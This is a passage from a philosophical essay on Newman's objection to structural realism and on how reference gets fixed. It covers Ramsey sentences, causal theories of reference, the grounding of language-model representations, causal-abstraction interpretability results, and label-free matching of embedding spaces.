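Structural realists have a narrower use for the restriction. They want a theory's Ramsey sentence to imply more about unobserved things than how many there are, and it will if its variables range only over natural relations. Psillos shares Ketland's doubt that structural realists are entitled to this move, because knowing that some classes are natural means knowing something besides structure. Dewar disagrees in *Ramsey equivalence*. When mathematicians describe the structure of a group, they single out a set of triples of its members, those in which the third is the product of the first two, so knowing the structure partly means knowing which set is special. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody can stipulate which relations in nature are natural the way mathematicians can stipulate which triples are special.

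Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi examined several restrictions in 2006 and, as Dewar reports, rejected them. Scientists sometimes discover that a property they took to be natural is a mixture of several. A Ramsey sentence about natural properties would then be false, although structural realists want it to survive changes of theory. A weaker restriction allows any *qualitative* property, one that concerns what things are like and not merely which things they are. But if each object has some qualitative property that nothing else has, we can join these properties with "or" to pick out any set of objects.

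Melia and Saatsi suggested adding laws instead. Scientists do not claim only that two properties happen to go together. They claim that one depends on the other, explains it or accompanies it by law. With L for "it is physically necessary that", the Ramsey sentence of the theory about the well becomes

∃X L[∀x (Wx → Xx) and ∀x (Xx → Fx)].

This means that there is some property X such that, by physical law, every drinker has X and everyone with X gets a fever. This claim is stronger than the previous one because it is false if drinkers get fevers only by coincidence. But it still doesn't imply anything about germs, since X can be the property of having drunk from the well. Dewar proves more generally that, if the variables are otherwise unrestricted, the new sentence is true whenever the theory fits the observations in every physically possible situation. This is because we can use the copying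 argument separately in each situation.

Dewar then combines the two ideas, using both laws and a restricted list of properties, and tests the result. If Ramsey sentences capture the structural content of theories, then theories with equivalent Ramsey sentences should be structurally equivalent. He finds that the combined proposal fails this test whether the list of permitted properties is short or long.

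If the list of natural properties is too short, theories that obviously agree count as different. For example, if "neutral" means "not charged", then "something is charged" and "something is not neutral" are translations of each other. Their Ramsey sentences are "there is a property that something has" and "there is a property that something lacks". If the only property on the list is one that everything has, the first is true and the second is false.

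We can avoid this by adding every property that is definable from those already on the list. But then theories that obviously differ count as equivalent. For example, "Everyone either carries the germ or does not" is trivially true, while "Everyone who carries the germ has the antibody" could easily be false. If "germ" and "antibody" both become variables, the second theory requires only that there be properties X and Y such that, by law, everyone who has X has Y. We can make that true by choosing the same property for both, so it becomes as trivial as the first. Dewar doubts that any further adjustment will help, and suggests that structural realists stop looking for a sentence that states a theory's structural content and instead say directly when two theories have the same structure.

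This difficulty is serious for structural realists but less serious for Lewis, because he was not trying to isolate the structural part of a theory. He could accept that a theory in which "charged" names a natural property differs from one in which "neutral" does.

### Ignorance of what fills the roles

Suppose the restriction works perfectly. Physicists have a complete theory, its variables range only over fundamental properties, and exactly one set of actual properties satisfies it. Lewis argued in *Ramseyan Humility* that people would still not know which properties these are.

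Two fundamental properties could have swapped roles in another possible world, so that the one that plays the role of charge in the actual world plays the role of mass there, and vice versa. Instruments would give the same readings in both worlds, because the readings depend only on the roles. The readings would also stay the same if a property that does not occur in the actual world replaced one of the two. People therefore cannot tell by observation which of these worlds they live in. Lewis accepted this ignorance and did not think it was harmful.

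The argument assumes that a property could have played a different role from the one it plays. Some philosophers reject this because they think that charge, for example, is nothing more than whatever attracts and repels in a certain way. On their view, once we know the role charge plays, there is nothing more to know about what it is.

Newman's problem was that too many actual relations fit a given structure. Here only one set of actual properties fits, and the rivals are merely possible. "Charge" can therefore refer to a single property, although people who use the word know that property only as the one that plays the role.

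## Causal contact as a way of fixing reference

According to *causal theories of reference*, a term refers to whatever its use is causally connected with in the right way. These theories build on the ordinary explanation of why "Billy" refers to Billy and not to the Taj Mahal: someone gave Billy the name and others picked it up, and the Taj Mahal had nothing to do with it. Few people would appeal to naturalness to explain this.

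### From first contact to later use

Saul Kripke developed the idea for names in lectures he gave in 1970. Putnam extended it to words for kinds of things, such as "water" and "gold", a few years before he turned against realism. The account has three stages:

1. *First contact.* Someone introduces a term for a thing they are in contact with, as parents do when they name a baby. To introduce a word for a kind, they pick out samples and apply the word to everything of the same kind. If nobody can perceive the thing, they can pick it out by its effects, for example as "whatever is making these people ill".
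2. *Passing on.* Other people learn the term, intend to use it for the same thing, and teach it to others.
3. *Later use.* A speaker at the end of the chain refers to the thing at the beginning, even if most of what the speaker believes about it is wrong.

Kripke used the example of Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic. Richard Dedekind had discovered them first. If "Peano" named whoever fits that description, it would name Dedekind, and people would be right to believe that Peano discovered the axioms. On the causal account, the name refers to Peano, so their belief is false. Carnap's method could not give this result, because it lets a term name whatever fits the theory.

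This matters for Newman's argument, in which every unwanted relation fits the theory as well as the intended one. In the detector example, suppose that q caused the click, event a, and that p and r have no effect on either event. We can satisfy the theory with p instead by letting only p have X and letting Y hold only between a and p. This relation has the same pattern as the intended one, but p did not help cause the click, so it had no influence on anyone who introduced the word "charged" to explain the click.

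If "joined to" stands for the relation between an event and a thing that affects it, only a and q are joined, and four of the 91 interpretations remain. In all four, q is charged, either alone or along with p, r or both.

Speakers do not have to understand this causal link, whereas they would have to understand Newman's causal proximity. A three-year-old can talk about the moon without knowing how moonlight reaches the eye.

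### Causation or a theory of causation

Putnam came to regard any causal condition as just more theory, open to reinterpretation like the rest. Michael Devitt, a defender of realism, answered in the 1980s that causation itself, rather than anyone's theory of it, fixes reference. On his view, "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say "cat", and reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change that. Similarly, a photograph is of Billy because light from Billy reached the film, even if someone misreads the caption.

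Devitt defends causation in the way Lewis defended naturalness, and a sceptic can still ask why causation matters more than other relations. If we swap Billy and the Taj Mahal throughout, we get a substitute for causation that links the Taj Mahal to people's use of "Billy", and the substitute holds just as surely as causation does. The best answer is that causation explains why people say "Billy" when they do, whereas the substitute is only a by-product of the swap. But this answer means that Devitt's defence relies on giving at least one relation, causation, a special status, much as Lewis gave one to natural properties.

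### Which cause, and which kind?

Every use of a word has many causes. Suppose a gas leak starts a fire in a kitchen. Light from the flames forms a pattern on the cook's retina, and the cook shouts "Fire!" Why does the word refer to the flames, and not to the leak or the pattern of light? Fred Dretske suggested looking at cases where a thing can cause the response by several routes. People can see a fire, smell it or feel its heat, and the fire is the nearest cause these routes share. Similarly, Perrin's measurements and the other methods of finding Avogadro's number all lead back to molecules. But a critic can reply that "fire" might refer to any of these patterns of light, smell or heat, since one of them is also present every time.

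Another difficulty is that a sample belongs to many kinds at once. Suppose a doctor examines three feverish villagers and introduces "the germ" for whatever is making them ill. All three carry the same strain of a bacterium. The strain belongs to a species, and the species to a larger family. If a traveller arrives with a different strain of the same species, contact alone cannot settle whether the traveller carries the germ, because the doctor was in contact with the strain, the species and the family at the same time. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because it concerns whether the samples count as members of a strain or as members of a species. The same problem leaves four interpretations in the detector example, because contact with q doesn't determine which of q's properties "charged" names, and so doesn't determine whether p and r have that property.

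Devitt and Kim Sterelny accepted that the person who introduces a term must have some description in mind, such as "this species". That settles the traveller's case, but we then have to explain what "species" refers to. We could instead let the term refer to the most natural kind the samples belong to, as Lewis might have done. This excludes arbitrary groupings, such as the three villagers plus the Taj Mahal, but strains and species are both reasonably natural, so naturalness may not settle which one the term refers to.

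A causal theory must also allow for mistakes. Someone who sees a horse on a dark night might say "cow". If "cow" refers to whatever causes people to say it, then it refers to anything that is either a cow or a horse on a dark night, and the speaker is right. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". His solution was that horses cause people to say "cow" only because cows do. If cows stopped having this effect, horses would stop too, but cows would still have it if horses did not. This works well for horses, but less well for the look of a cow. Cows cause people to say "cow" largely because of how they look, so on Fodor's account the word might refer to the appearance rather than the animal.

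### Reference without knowledge

Even if we could solve all three problems, a causal link might fix what people refer to without telling them much about it. Eilan (2013), in *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, argues that Newman's objection applies to every causal theory of perception, not only to Russell's structural version. If any such theory is true, Eilan argues, at least one of these claims is false:

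- The state of mind-independent objects makes our perceptual judgements true or false.
- The concepts in those judgements refer to intrinsic properties of the objects, ones that do not depend on anyone's mind.
- Experience gives us knowledge of these properties.

If an experience of a table is an effect that the table produces, then we seem to learn from it only that something out there has whatever properties produce such effects, a claim close to a Ramsey sentence. A causal theory of reference can save the first two claims, because our words may refer to the properties that cause our experiences whether or not we know what those properties are. It does not save the third. Lewis accepted similar ignorance about the fundamental properties of physics, but ignorance about the shape of a table is harder to accept.

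Eilan keeps all three claims and gives up the causal theory of perception. On the *relational* account that replaces it, seeing a table is a relation between a person and the table, so the table is part of the experience and not merely its cause. This may explain how people know what shape is. It does less to explain how people know what germs and electric charge are, which nobody perceives and which people know only through their effects.

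### Structure that a system uses

The same questions arise about the internal states of brains and computers. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A learner could look up one string of characters after another without finding out what any of them stands for. Language models face a similar problem if they learn only from text. They represent words as *vectors*, which are lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether these vectors can refer to anything outside language without a human to interpret them.

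One answer is that the vectors match the world in structure. For example, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 numerical codes for a few colours, and it produced good codes for other colour words, as if it had learned how colours are arranged. Coelho Mollo and Millière, citing Newman, reply that a structural match cannot be enough, because mappings between two sets of things are "trivial to find". In their view, it can contribute to meaning only alongside two other relations. One is *causal-informational*, which means the internal state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The other is *historical*, which means evolution or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

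They also discuss the philosopher Nicholas Shea's requirement that the system *exploit* the relation. Smoke represents fire for an animal only if the animal uses it as a sign of fire, for instance by running away. For structure, Shea requires that the relation among the internal states affect the system's processing and that the matching relation in the world matter to the system's task.

Shea's best-known example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains *place cells*. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When a rat plans a route, activity passes from cell to cell through the places along it. So activation between cells affects where the rat goes, and distance in the maze matters to a rat that wants food. By Newman's copying argument, some relation among the same cells also has the structure of a district of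 Paris, but nothing in the rat's brain responds to that relation.

Shea's requirement therefore excludes copied relations, but it does not remove the ambiguity that symmetry creates. Suppose a maze has four corners in a ring, and a rat has one cell for each. As with the ring of acquaintances, eight of the 24 possible pairings fit the pattern. If we know which cell fires at the north corner, two remain. If we also know which cell fires at a neighbouring corner, only one does. A few causal links and a known relation can fix what the other cells stand for.

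It is less clear that exploited structure is a separate way of representing things. Its defenders regard it as significantly different from mere detection, but Artiga (2026) doubts that the notion can support this distinction. A thermometer is a simple detector, yet the possible heights of its mercury form a series that matches the series of temperatures, and people exploit this match whenever they read the scale. This hardly matters for Newman's problem. If structural representation turns out to be a complicated kind of detection, causal links are even more important than Shea's account suggests.

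### How a language model could inherit reference

The passage that cites Newman comes from the April 2023 version of the paper. The June 2025 revision omits the section on structure. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (February 2026), requires only the causal-informational and historical relations, and concludes that language models can have both, even if they learn only from text.

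Language models can acquire a causal relation to things in the world through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who worked with the metal. *The Vector Grounding Problem* treats a language model as one more link in such a chain. What people write about uranium depends partly on how uranium behaves, so a model's internal states can indirectly carry information about uranium.

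The historical relation is meant to explain error. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Likewise, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent what is there when they respond to the undrawn edges in the Kanizsa triangle illusion. A state can be wrong most of the time without changing what it represents. An animal's predator alarm may usually be false, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but it is still about predators. Similarly, if people learned the word "cow" to talk about cows, its meaning does not include horses mistaken for cows on dark nights.

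A language model first learns to predict the next word, which is a task about text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can give its internal states a function that concerns the world. Developers ask people to compare the model's answers, often partly for factual accuracy, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Internal states that help it answer accurately are kept because they carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone might be enough in some areas. Each situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising phrases.

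The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively minor stage of training made the difference between meaning and no meaning. The reply is that ability and meaning are separate. Simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complex machine might produce impressive results without any such states.

Their "Swamp LLM" case shows how much weight they put on history. In it, someone sets an untrained model's parameters at random and, by an extraordinary coincidence, they exactly match those of a trained model. The two models have the same internal structure and would give the same answers, but they hold that only the trained model's states refer to anything. This view is directly opposed to a structural theory of meaning. It also separates meaning from usefulness, since a person who asked the accidental model about uranium would get equally good information.

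The argument from human feedback has a more practical weakness. Raters who compare answers can reward only what they *believe* to be accurate. If they share a mistaken belief, an internal state that tracks their opinion will earn the model more reward than one that tracks the fact. Where opinion and fact agree, both kinds of state earn the same reward, so it is unclear which kind training selects for. This is the same problem as with the causal chain, with the raters' judgement in place of the pattern on the cook's retina.

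The 2025 revision briefly dismisses this kind of worry, about whether content is determinate, as misguided. Its reason is that theories of representation are scientific theories meant to explain behaviour. That may be reasonable for a cognitive scientist, who can explain a frog's success at catching flies without deciding whether its brain represents *fly* or *small dark moving thing*. It is less satisfactory for someone who needs to know whether a machine is reporting a fire or reporting what people would take to be a fire.

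According to the same revision, cameras and robot bodies do not automatically help, because what matters is what training selects for. In SayCan, for example, a language model splits instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody retrains the model when the robot fails, so the model's states gain no new connection to the world. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that change its surroundings in the intended way. This standard of success is closer to the facts, though developers still have to measure success somehow.

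### Cheaper reference, and reference by degrees

Some philosophers think that a model's words can refer without any special function in its internal states. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two such views. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have a history of use by people who referred to things with them, so the text is more than bare strings of letters. A community's causal links to Peano fix what "Peano" refers to, even if a single user knows little about him. Steffen Koch makes a similar case for names and certain other terms, using Kripke's causal chains.

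This account explains with few assumptions how a model's words refer, although Kripke's second stage required the learner to intend to use the word as others do, and it is debatable whether a language model intends anything. But the account does not cover the model's internal variables, which were not passed from speaker to speaker as words are. If a system prints "The kitchen is on fire", the sentence may, by inheritance, be about the kitchen and about fire. It doesn't follow that any variable inside the system stands for fire, or that the sentence depends on such a variable. Rhee makes a related complaint, that a chain of use does not explain how a model's internal organisation uses the inherited reference.

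Rhee proposes replacing the single link between a word and a thing with a *referential profile*, the whole set of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and habits of correction through which people converge on what they are talking about. Someone who can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about each and accept correction has a good claim to be referring to the right one. On this view, a language model has a derivative kind of reference, because training turns the traces of such practices in human text into stable numerical relations. The account describes well how people judge what others mean. But the relations among words in a profile are also a pattern, so Newman's argument applies to them unless some part of the profile involves something outside language. Correction can, for example when one traveller shows another that they have arrived in the wrong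 Paris.

Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, also rejects a simple yes or no. He distinguishes functional, social and causal grounding, each of which comes in degrees, and concludes that language models have a decent amount of functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. His strongest evidence is that they develop world models. It is plausible that grounding comes in degrees, since a newborn's grasp of meaning is weaker than an adult's. However, a high degree of grounding does not identify what any particular state refers to, and calling a set of variables a model of *this* world already assumes that something besides structure connects them to it.

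In the 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's internal states have "alien" contents. Training may lead a model to track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but that people have never distinguished, even though people wrote the text it learned from. Causal contact could then settle exactly what a variable refers to, but people might have no word for it.

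## Matching concepts to neural networks by structure

Researchers who study neural networks often start with a concept, such as "these two match", and look inside the network for whatever has the same role. They can read and overwrite every number in the network, so they can test how many candidates fit the concept. How many fit depends heavily on how freely the researchers may map the network's numbers onto the concept.

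### Testing an interpretation by intervention

Psychologists use a task called *hierarchical equality* to test abstract thinking in children and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. For example, the answer is "yes" for a pair of circles and a pair of stars, but "no" if the stars are replaced by a square and a triangle. An obvious algorithm for the task has two inner variables, L for whether the left pair matches and R for whether the right pair matches, and answers "yes" if L and R are equal.

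A network might answer correctly without containing anything that corresponds to L or R. *Causal abstraction* is a way to check whether it does. A researcher proposes a map from the network's internal numbers to the algorithm's variables, then changes the numbers and makes the corresponding changes to the variables. The network implements the algorithm under that map if every change to the network affects the answer in the same way as the corresponding change to the algorithm.

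The usual test is an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on two circles and two stars. L and R are both "match", so the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on an input whose left pair is a circle and a square, and record the part of the network that the map assigns to L.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite that part with the recorded values.
4. In the algorithm, L is now "differ" and R is still "match", so the answer should be "no". Check whether the network also answers "no".

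*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests that the network passes. On this task, guessing would score about 50%.

This test requires that changing the variable changes the answer, so one might expect it to exclude Newman's copied relations, as Shea's requirement of exploited structure does.

But a concept is seldom confined to a distinct group of neurons. Researchers therefore begin the map with a conversion of the numbers in a layer into equally many new variables, and assign some of these to L. To intervene, they convert the layer, overwrite those variables and convert back, so the conversion must be reversible. Most researchers allow only linear conversions, such as rotations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the layer's original numbers. They train the conversion so that the map passes as many tests as possible.

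### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the conversion can be any reversible function. They proved that a network that solves a task then implements *every* algorithm for that task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
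- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm could produce from some input, as in the four steps above.

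The proof works through the network layer by layer. Since every input produces different activations in a layer, a complicated enough conversion can identify the input from its activations, calculate L, and put the result in one of the new variables. The other variables preserve the remaining information. When a researcher overwrites L and converts back, the conversion selects activations that make the later layers produce the algorithm's answer for the new value of L. The network doesn't need to compare two objects, because the conversion does it.

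This is closer to Ketland's theorem than to Newman's original argument. The map must leave the inputs unchanged, and the answer must be read in the ordinary way, so the inputs and the answer have fixed meanings, like observational terms. Only what lies between them is open to interpretation. The assumption that the network solves the task corresponds to Ketland's requirement of an empirically correct model, and the assumption about distinct activations corresponds to having enough unobserved things. The interventions have real effects, but they don't limit the interpretation much when anything may count as a part of the network.

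### Maps for untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable conversion exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether they could, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, until it was over 99% accurate at hierarchical equality. With linear maps, they could find L and R in the early layers, but the maps' accuracy fell substantially in the third, as it might if the network computed L and R early and then merged them. With non-linear maps, built from a ten-layer reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most flexible maps even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

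They then turned to language models and a task called *indirect object identification*. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second in the text. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

The researchers used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but they could align the algorithm with all four by using non-linear maps. When they gave the models random weights, the alignment was 100% accurate at every size. A random model cannot complete the sentence correctly, so it does not meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and this result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

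These maps also worked on new sentences, so they had not simply memorised their training examples, but the new sentences reused the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested a 410-million-parameter model with names that were not in the map's training data, they found no map that worked for the random version. For the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. This is the clearest sign in their results of a difference between a pattern in the network and one that the map supplies.

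The complexity of the map may be another sign. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that as a network learns a task, it leaves less of the computation to the map, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

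They call this choice a dilemma. If we allow every map, we learn almost nothing from the claim that a network implements an algorithm. Allowing only linear maps means assuming that networks store information linearly, which is not always true. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences can use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence.

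### Which maps should count?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem with an older debate about computers and minds. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) gave *triviality arguments* against simple accounts of what it takes to run a program. Suppose a rock passes through a series of states as it warms in the sun. If we pair each state with a step of some program, then on a simple enough account the rock runs that program. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also affect one another as the parts of the program do, including in situations that never arise. The new theorem is a stronger triviality argument because its maps preserve these causal links.

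Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the result. With the right map, someone could control the network by setting L and R, and they think that is enough for implementation in a minimal sense. But they deny that every implementation explains how a system works.

They illustrate the difference with a small circuit. It computes L, and then computes the answer directly from all four objects, without comparing the right pair on its own. We can still find R in it by defining R as "match" when L and the answer correspond (L is "match" and the answer is "yes", or L is "differ" and the answer is "no"), and as "differ" otherwise. This gives R the correct value for every input. But if we intervene to change L and leave R alone, we have to replace the rule by which the circuit computes its answer. Many people would deny that such a circuit works out whether the right pair matches.

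We could exclude such cases by allowing only natural variables, much as Lewis restricted reference to natural properties, or by starting with an independent theory of what internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues point out that neither restriction follows from an interest in control alone. They put more weight on generalisation. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces. If the child really uses L and R, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. We have little reason to expect this if only a contrived conversion can find the variables. In language models, linear maps have helped researchers predict behaviour on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

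This proposal is close to Weatherson's view that the naturalness relevant to meaning is the kind that makes generalising reasonable. The experiment with new names supports it, because the map for the random model failed where it had to generalise.

However, Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard such maps are to find. They write that Sutter and colleagues found learning them strikingly difficult, and that reversible networks could not learn them at all. This is true of only one of the three algorithms tested on hierarchical equality, the one whose inner variable is a copy of the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other two algorithms and for the language task.

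In the one case that failed, a map trained on 1,000 examples could pass over 99% of the tests it had trained on, but with 1.28 million examples it could not get above 55% even on those. Sutter and colleagues suspected that the trained network makes inputs with the same values of L and R hard to tell apart, so they measured the distances between examples. Among the inputs, the closest two examples that differed in L or R were about twice as far apart as the closest two that agreed on both. By the third layer, they were about 45 times as far apart. The network had made differences that didn't affect the answer much smaller relative to those that did. Different inputs still had different activations, as the theorem requires, but the gaps were apparently too small for the map to use. In practice, this limits which interpretations anyone can fit to a network that discards irrelevant information.

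### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Simple maps can also leave a lot undecided. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own.

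They found 85 perfect circuits. For each, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", on the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all, not counting versions that merely swap the labels "true" and "false". They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions succeeded every time. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

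As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size on several logical operations at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four operations. Each additional operation gives the same neurons more to do, so fewer interpretations fit.

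Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit solves the problem, since a rival explanation may need only one more neuron. They also ask whether we need a unique explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any of the 45,543 interpretations, but that won't work for someone who wants to know whether a particular neuron stands for "either input is true", because the interpretations disagree about that.

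### Fixing the relation in advance

In all these experiments, the researchers could choose which features of the network to treat as the concept. This changes if they choose a relation beforehand and then check whether two systems agree on it.

Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) chose nearness as the relation to match in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. In a language model, words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. A brain scan taken while someone reads or hears a word also gives a vector, with one number for the activity at each location. Li and colleagues compared the two sets of vectors, using scans of eight people reading from *Harry Potter* and 19 people listening to stories.

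They discuss Newman's objection, partly in reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who call structural mappings trivial to find. They agree it would be trivial to claim that *some* relation among brain responses has the same structure as the word vectors. But they claim a match between two specific relations, nearness among the word vectors and nearness among the scans, and they regard these as the same relation. They note that Newman himself suggested specifying the relation as a remedy.

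The reply escapes Newman's copying proof, but the match is between two systems of representation. If "cat" is near "dog" in both, the brain and the model organise words in a similar way, but this alone does not show that either vector refers to cats. Li and colleagues suggest, following Carnap, that nearness can help fix meaning if the system uses it. Their experiments measure how well the patterns match, but do not test whether the brain or the model uses distances between words.

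To test the match, the researchers rotated the brain vectors to line up with the word vectors, then tried to identify from the scan which word a person had read. At best, the correct word was among the ten nearest candidates about 25% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.77% of the time for the 1,291 words of the *Harry Potter* data and 2.62% for the 381 words of the other data. fastText, an older set of word vectors, reached about 6%. Larger language models generally did better.

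The researchers fitted the rotation to about 950 labelled pairs, each linking a scan to a word, so they did not find it from structure alone. They then tested it on words outside that set. They call 950 a small number, which is fair for vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Still, enough labelled pairs can fix a rotation by themselves, just as two known landmarks can orient a map. The shared structure explains why the rotation also worked for other words.

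### Matching without labels

Other researchers have used no labelled pairs at all. Some AI models turn a whole text into a single vector, called an *embedding*. Two such models usually give the same text unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues built a system called vec2vec that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's. They trained it on a million embeddings from each model, and the two sets had no text in common.

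The training rewards a translation for meeting several conditions. As a group, the translated vectors should be indistinguishable from the second model's real embeddings. Translating a vector into the second model's space and back should return roughly the original. Two vectors should also be about as similar after translation as before, which explicitly requires the translation to preserve structure.

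In the main test, Jha and colleagues translated one model's embedding of a text into a second model's embedding space and looked for the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings from the second model. The nearest one belonged to the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. Without translation, the rate for unrelated models was 0%. This is strong evidence that structure can sometimes determine a match without labels.

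The method did not always work. For one pair of models, the score fell from 91% to 0% without the condition on similarities, though dropping other parts of the method was just as damaging. The score fell to 1% with 10,000 embeddings from the first model instead of a million. Translating to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, gave scores between 0% and 72%. Training was also unreliable for unrelated models. Only three of 15 attempts reached 80% in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Someone without labelled pairs would need another way to recognise the good attempts.

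In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match pictures with words. For each category, such as cats or airplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many images and, separately, a language model's vectors for several descriptions. From these averages they made two tables of similarities between categories, one for each model. They then removed the labels from one table and looked for the pairing of categories that made the two tables agree best.

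The number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of categories. Thirty categories allow about 2.7 × 10³² pairings, and even a leading commercial program failed on smaller problems. Schnaus and colleagues developed a better search method and applied it to 33 vision models and 27 language models. They found good matches for many sets of categories and used the method to build a simple image classifier without labelled images. But success varied greatly with the choice of categories, so they also developed a way to select sets likely to work.

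### Near-symmetries

Symmetry helps explain why the choice of categories matters. As with the ring of acquaintances, every automorphism of a structure gives an equally good match. Tables of measured similarities rarely have an exact automorphism other than leaving everything in place, but they can easily have *near-automorphisms*, reshufflings that change the pattern only slightly. If a reshuffling changes the pattern less than the two models differ from each other, we cannot reliably identify the right match by structure alone.

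Here is an invented example with three categories. The last column shows what happens if we mistake the language model's "cat" for "dog" and vice versa.

| Similarity between | Vision model | Language model, matched correctly | Language model, cat and dog swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cat and airplane | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Dog and airplane | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
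| Sum of squared differences from the vision model | | 0.0204 | 0.0174 |

The wrong match fits slightly better than the right one. The other four pairings fit much worse, with sums of at least 0.45, so the structure clearly identifies the airplane but not which animal is which.

A fourth category can break the tie. Suppose that wolves have a similarity of 0.9 to dogs and 0.5 to cats in the vision model, and 0.8 and 0.4 in the language model. This adds 0.02 to the sum for the correct match and 0.34 to the sum for the swapped one. Wolves play the same role here as the fifth acquaintance in Newman's ring. But adding a category doesn't always help, since the new one may itself be hard to distinguish from its neighbours.

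Matching by structure can fail when the structure is too regular. For example, a circle of twelve evenly spaced hues has 24 automorphisms, so its structure alone could not identify red. The colours people see are less regular. A strong yellow, for instance, looks much lighter than a strong blue. A match based on similarity would have to rely on irregularities like that.

Near-symmetry may also explain some of vec2vec's errors. Jha and colleagues tested it on medical records, which resemble one another more than most texts do. For one pair of models, the nearest embedding belonged to the right record only 8% of the time, but the right record ranked about 346th out of 8,192 on average, compared with 4,096th by chance. The translated embeddings were in roughly the right region but were usually closer to a similar record than to the right one. The records also differed from the Wikipedia-based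 texts used in training, which may account for part of the difference. Not every failure involves symmetry, since an unsuccessful training run may have missed a good translation that was available.

This also explains why the results with causal abstraction were so different. Vec2vec and blind matching keep the similarities fixed, so a wrong match can succeed only if it preserves them almost as well as the right one. In causal abstraction, an unrestricted conversion can construct whatever relation the algorithm requires. Large, irregular structures help rule out wrong matches only when we cannot redefine the relation to fit them.

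### Are models converging?

Label-free matching would be easier if AI models tended to organise the world in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Jha and colleagues consider their translations evidence for a strong version of the hypothesis.

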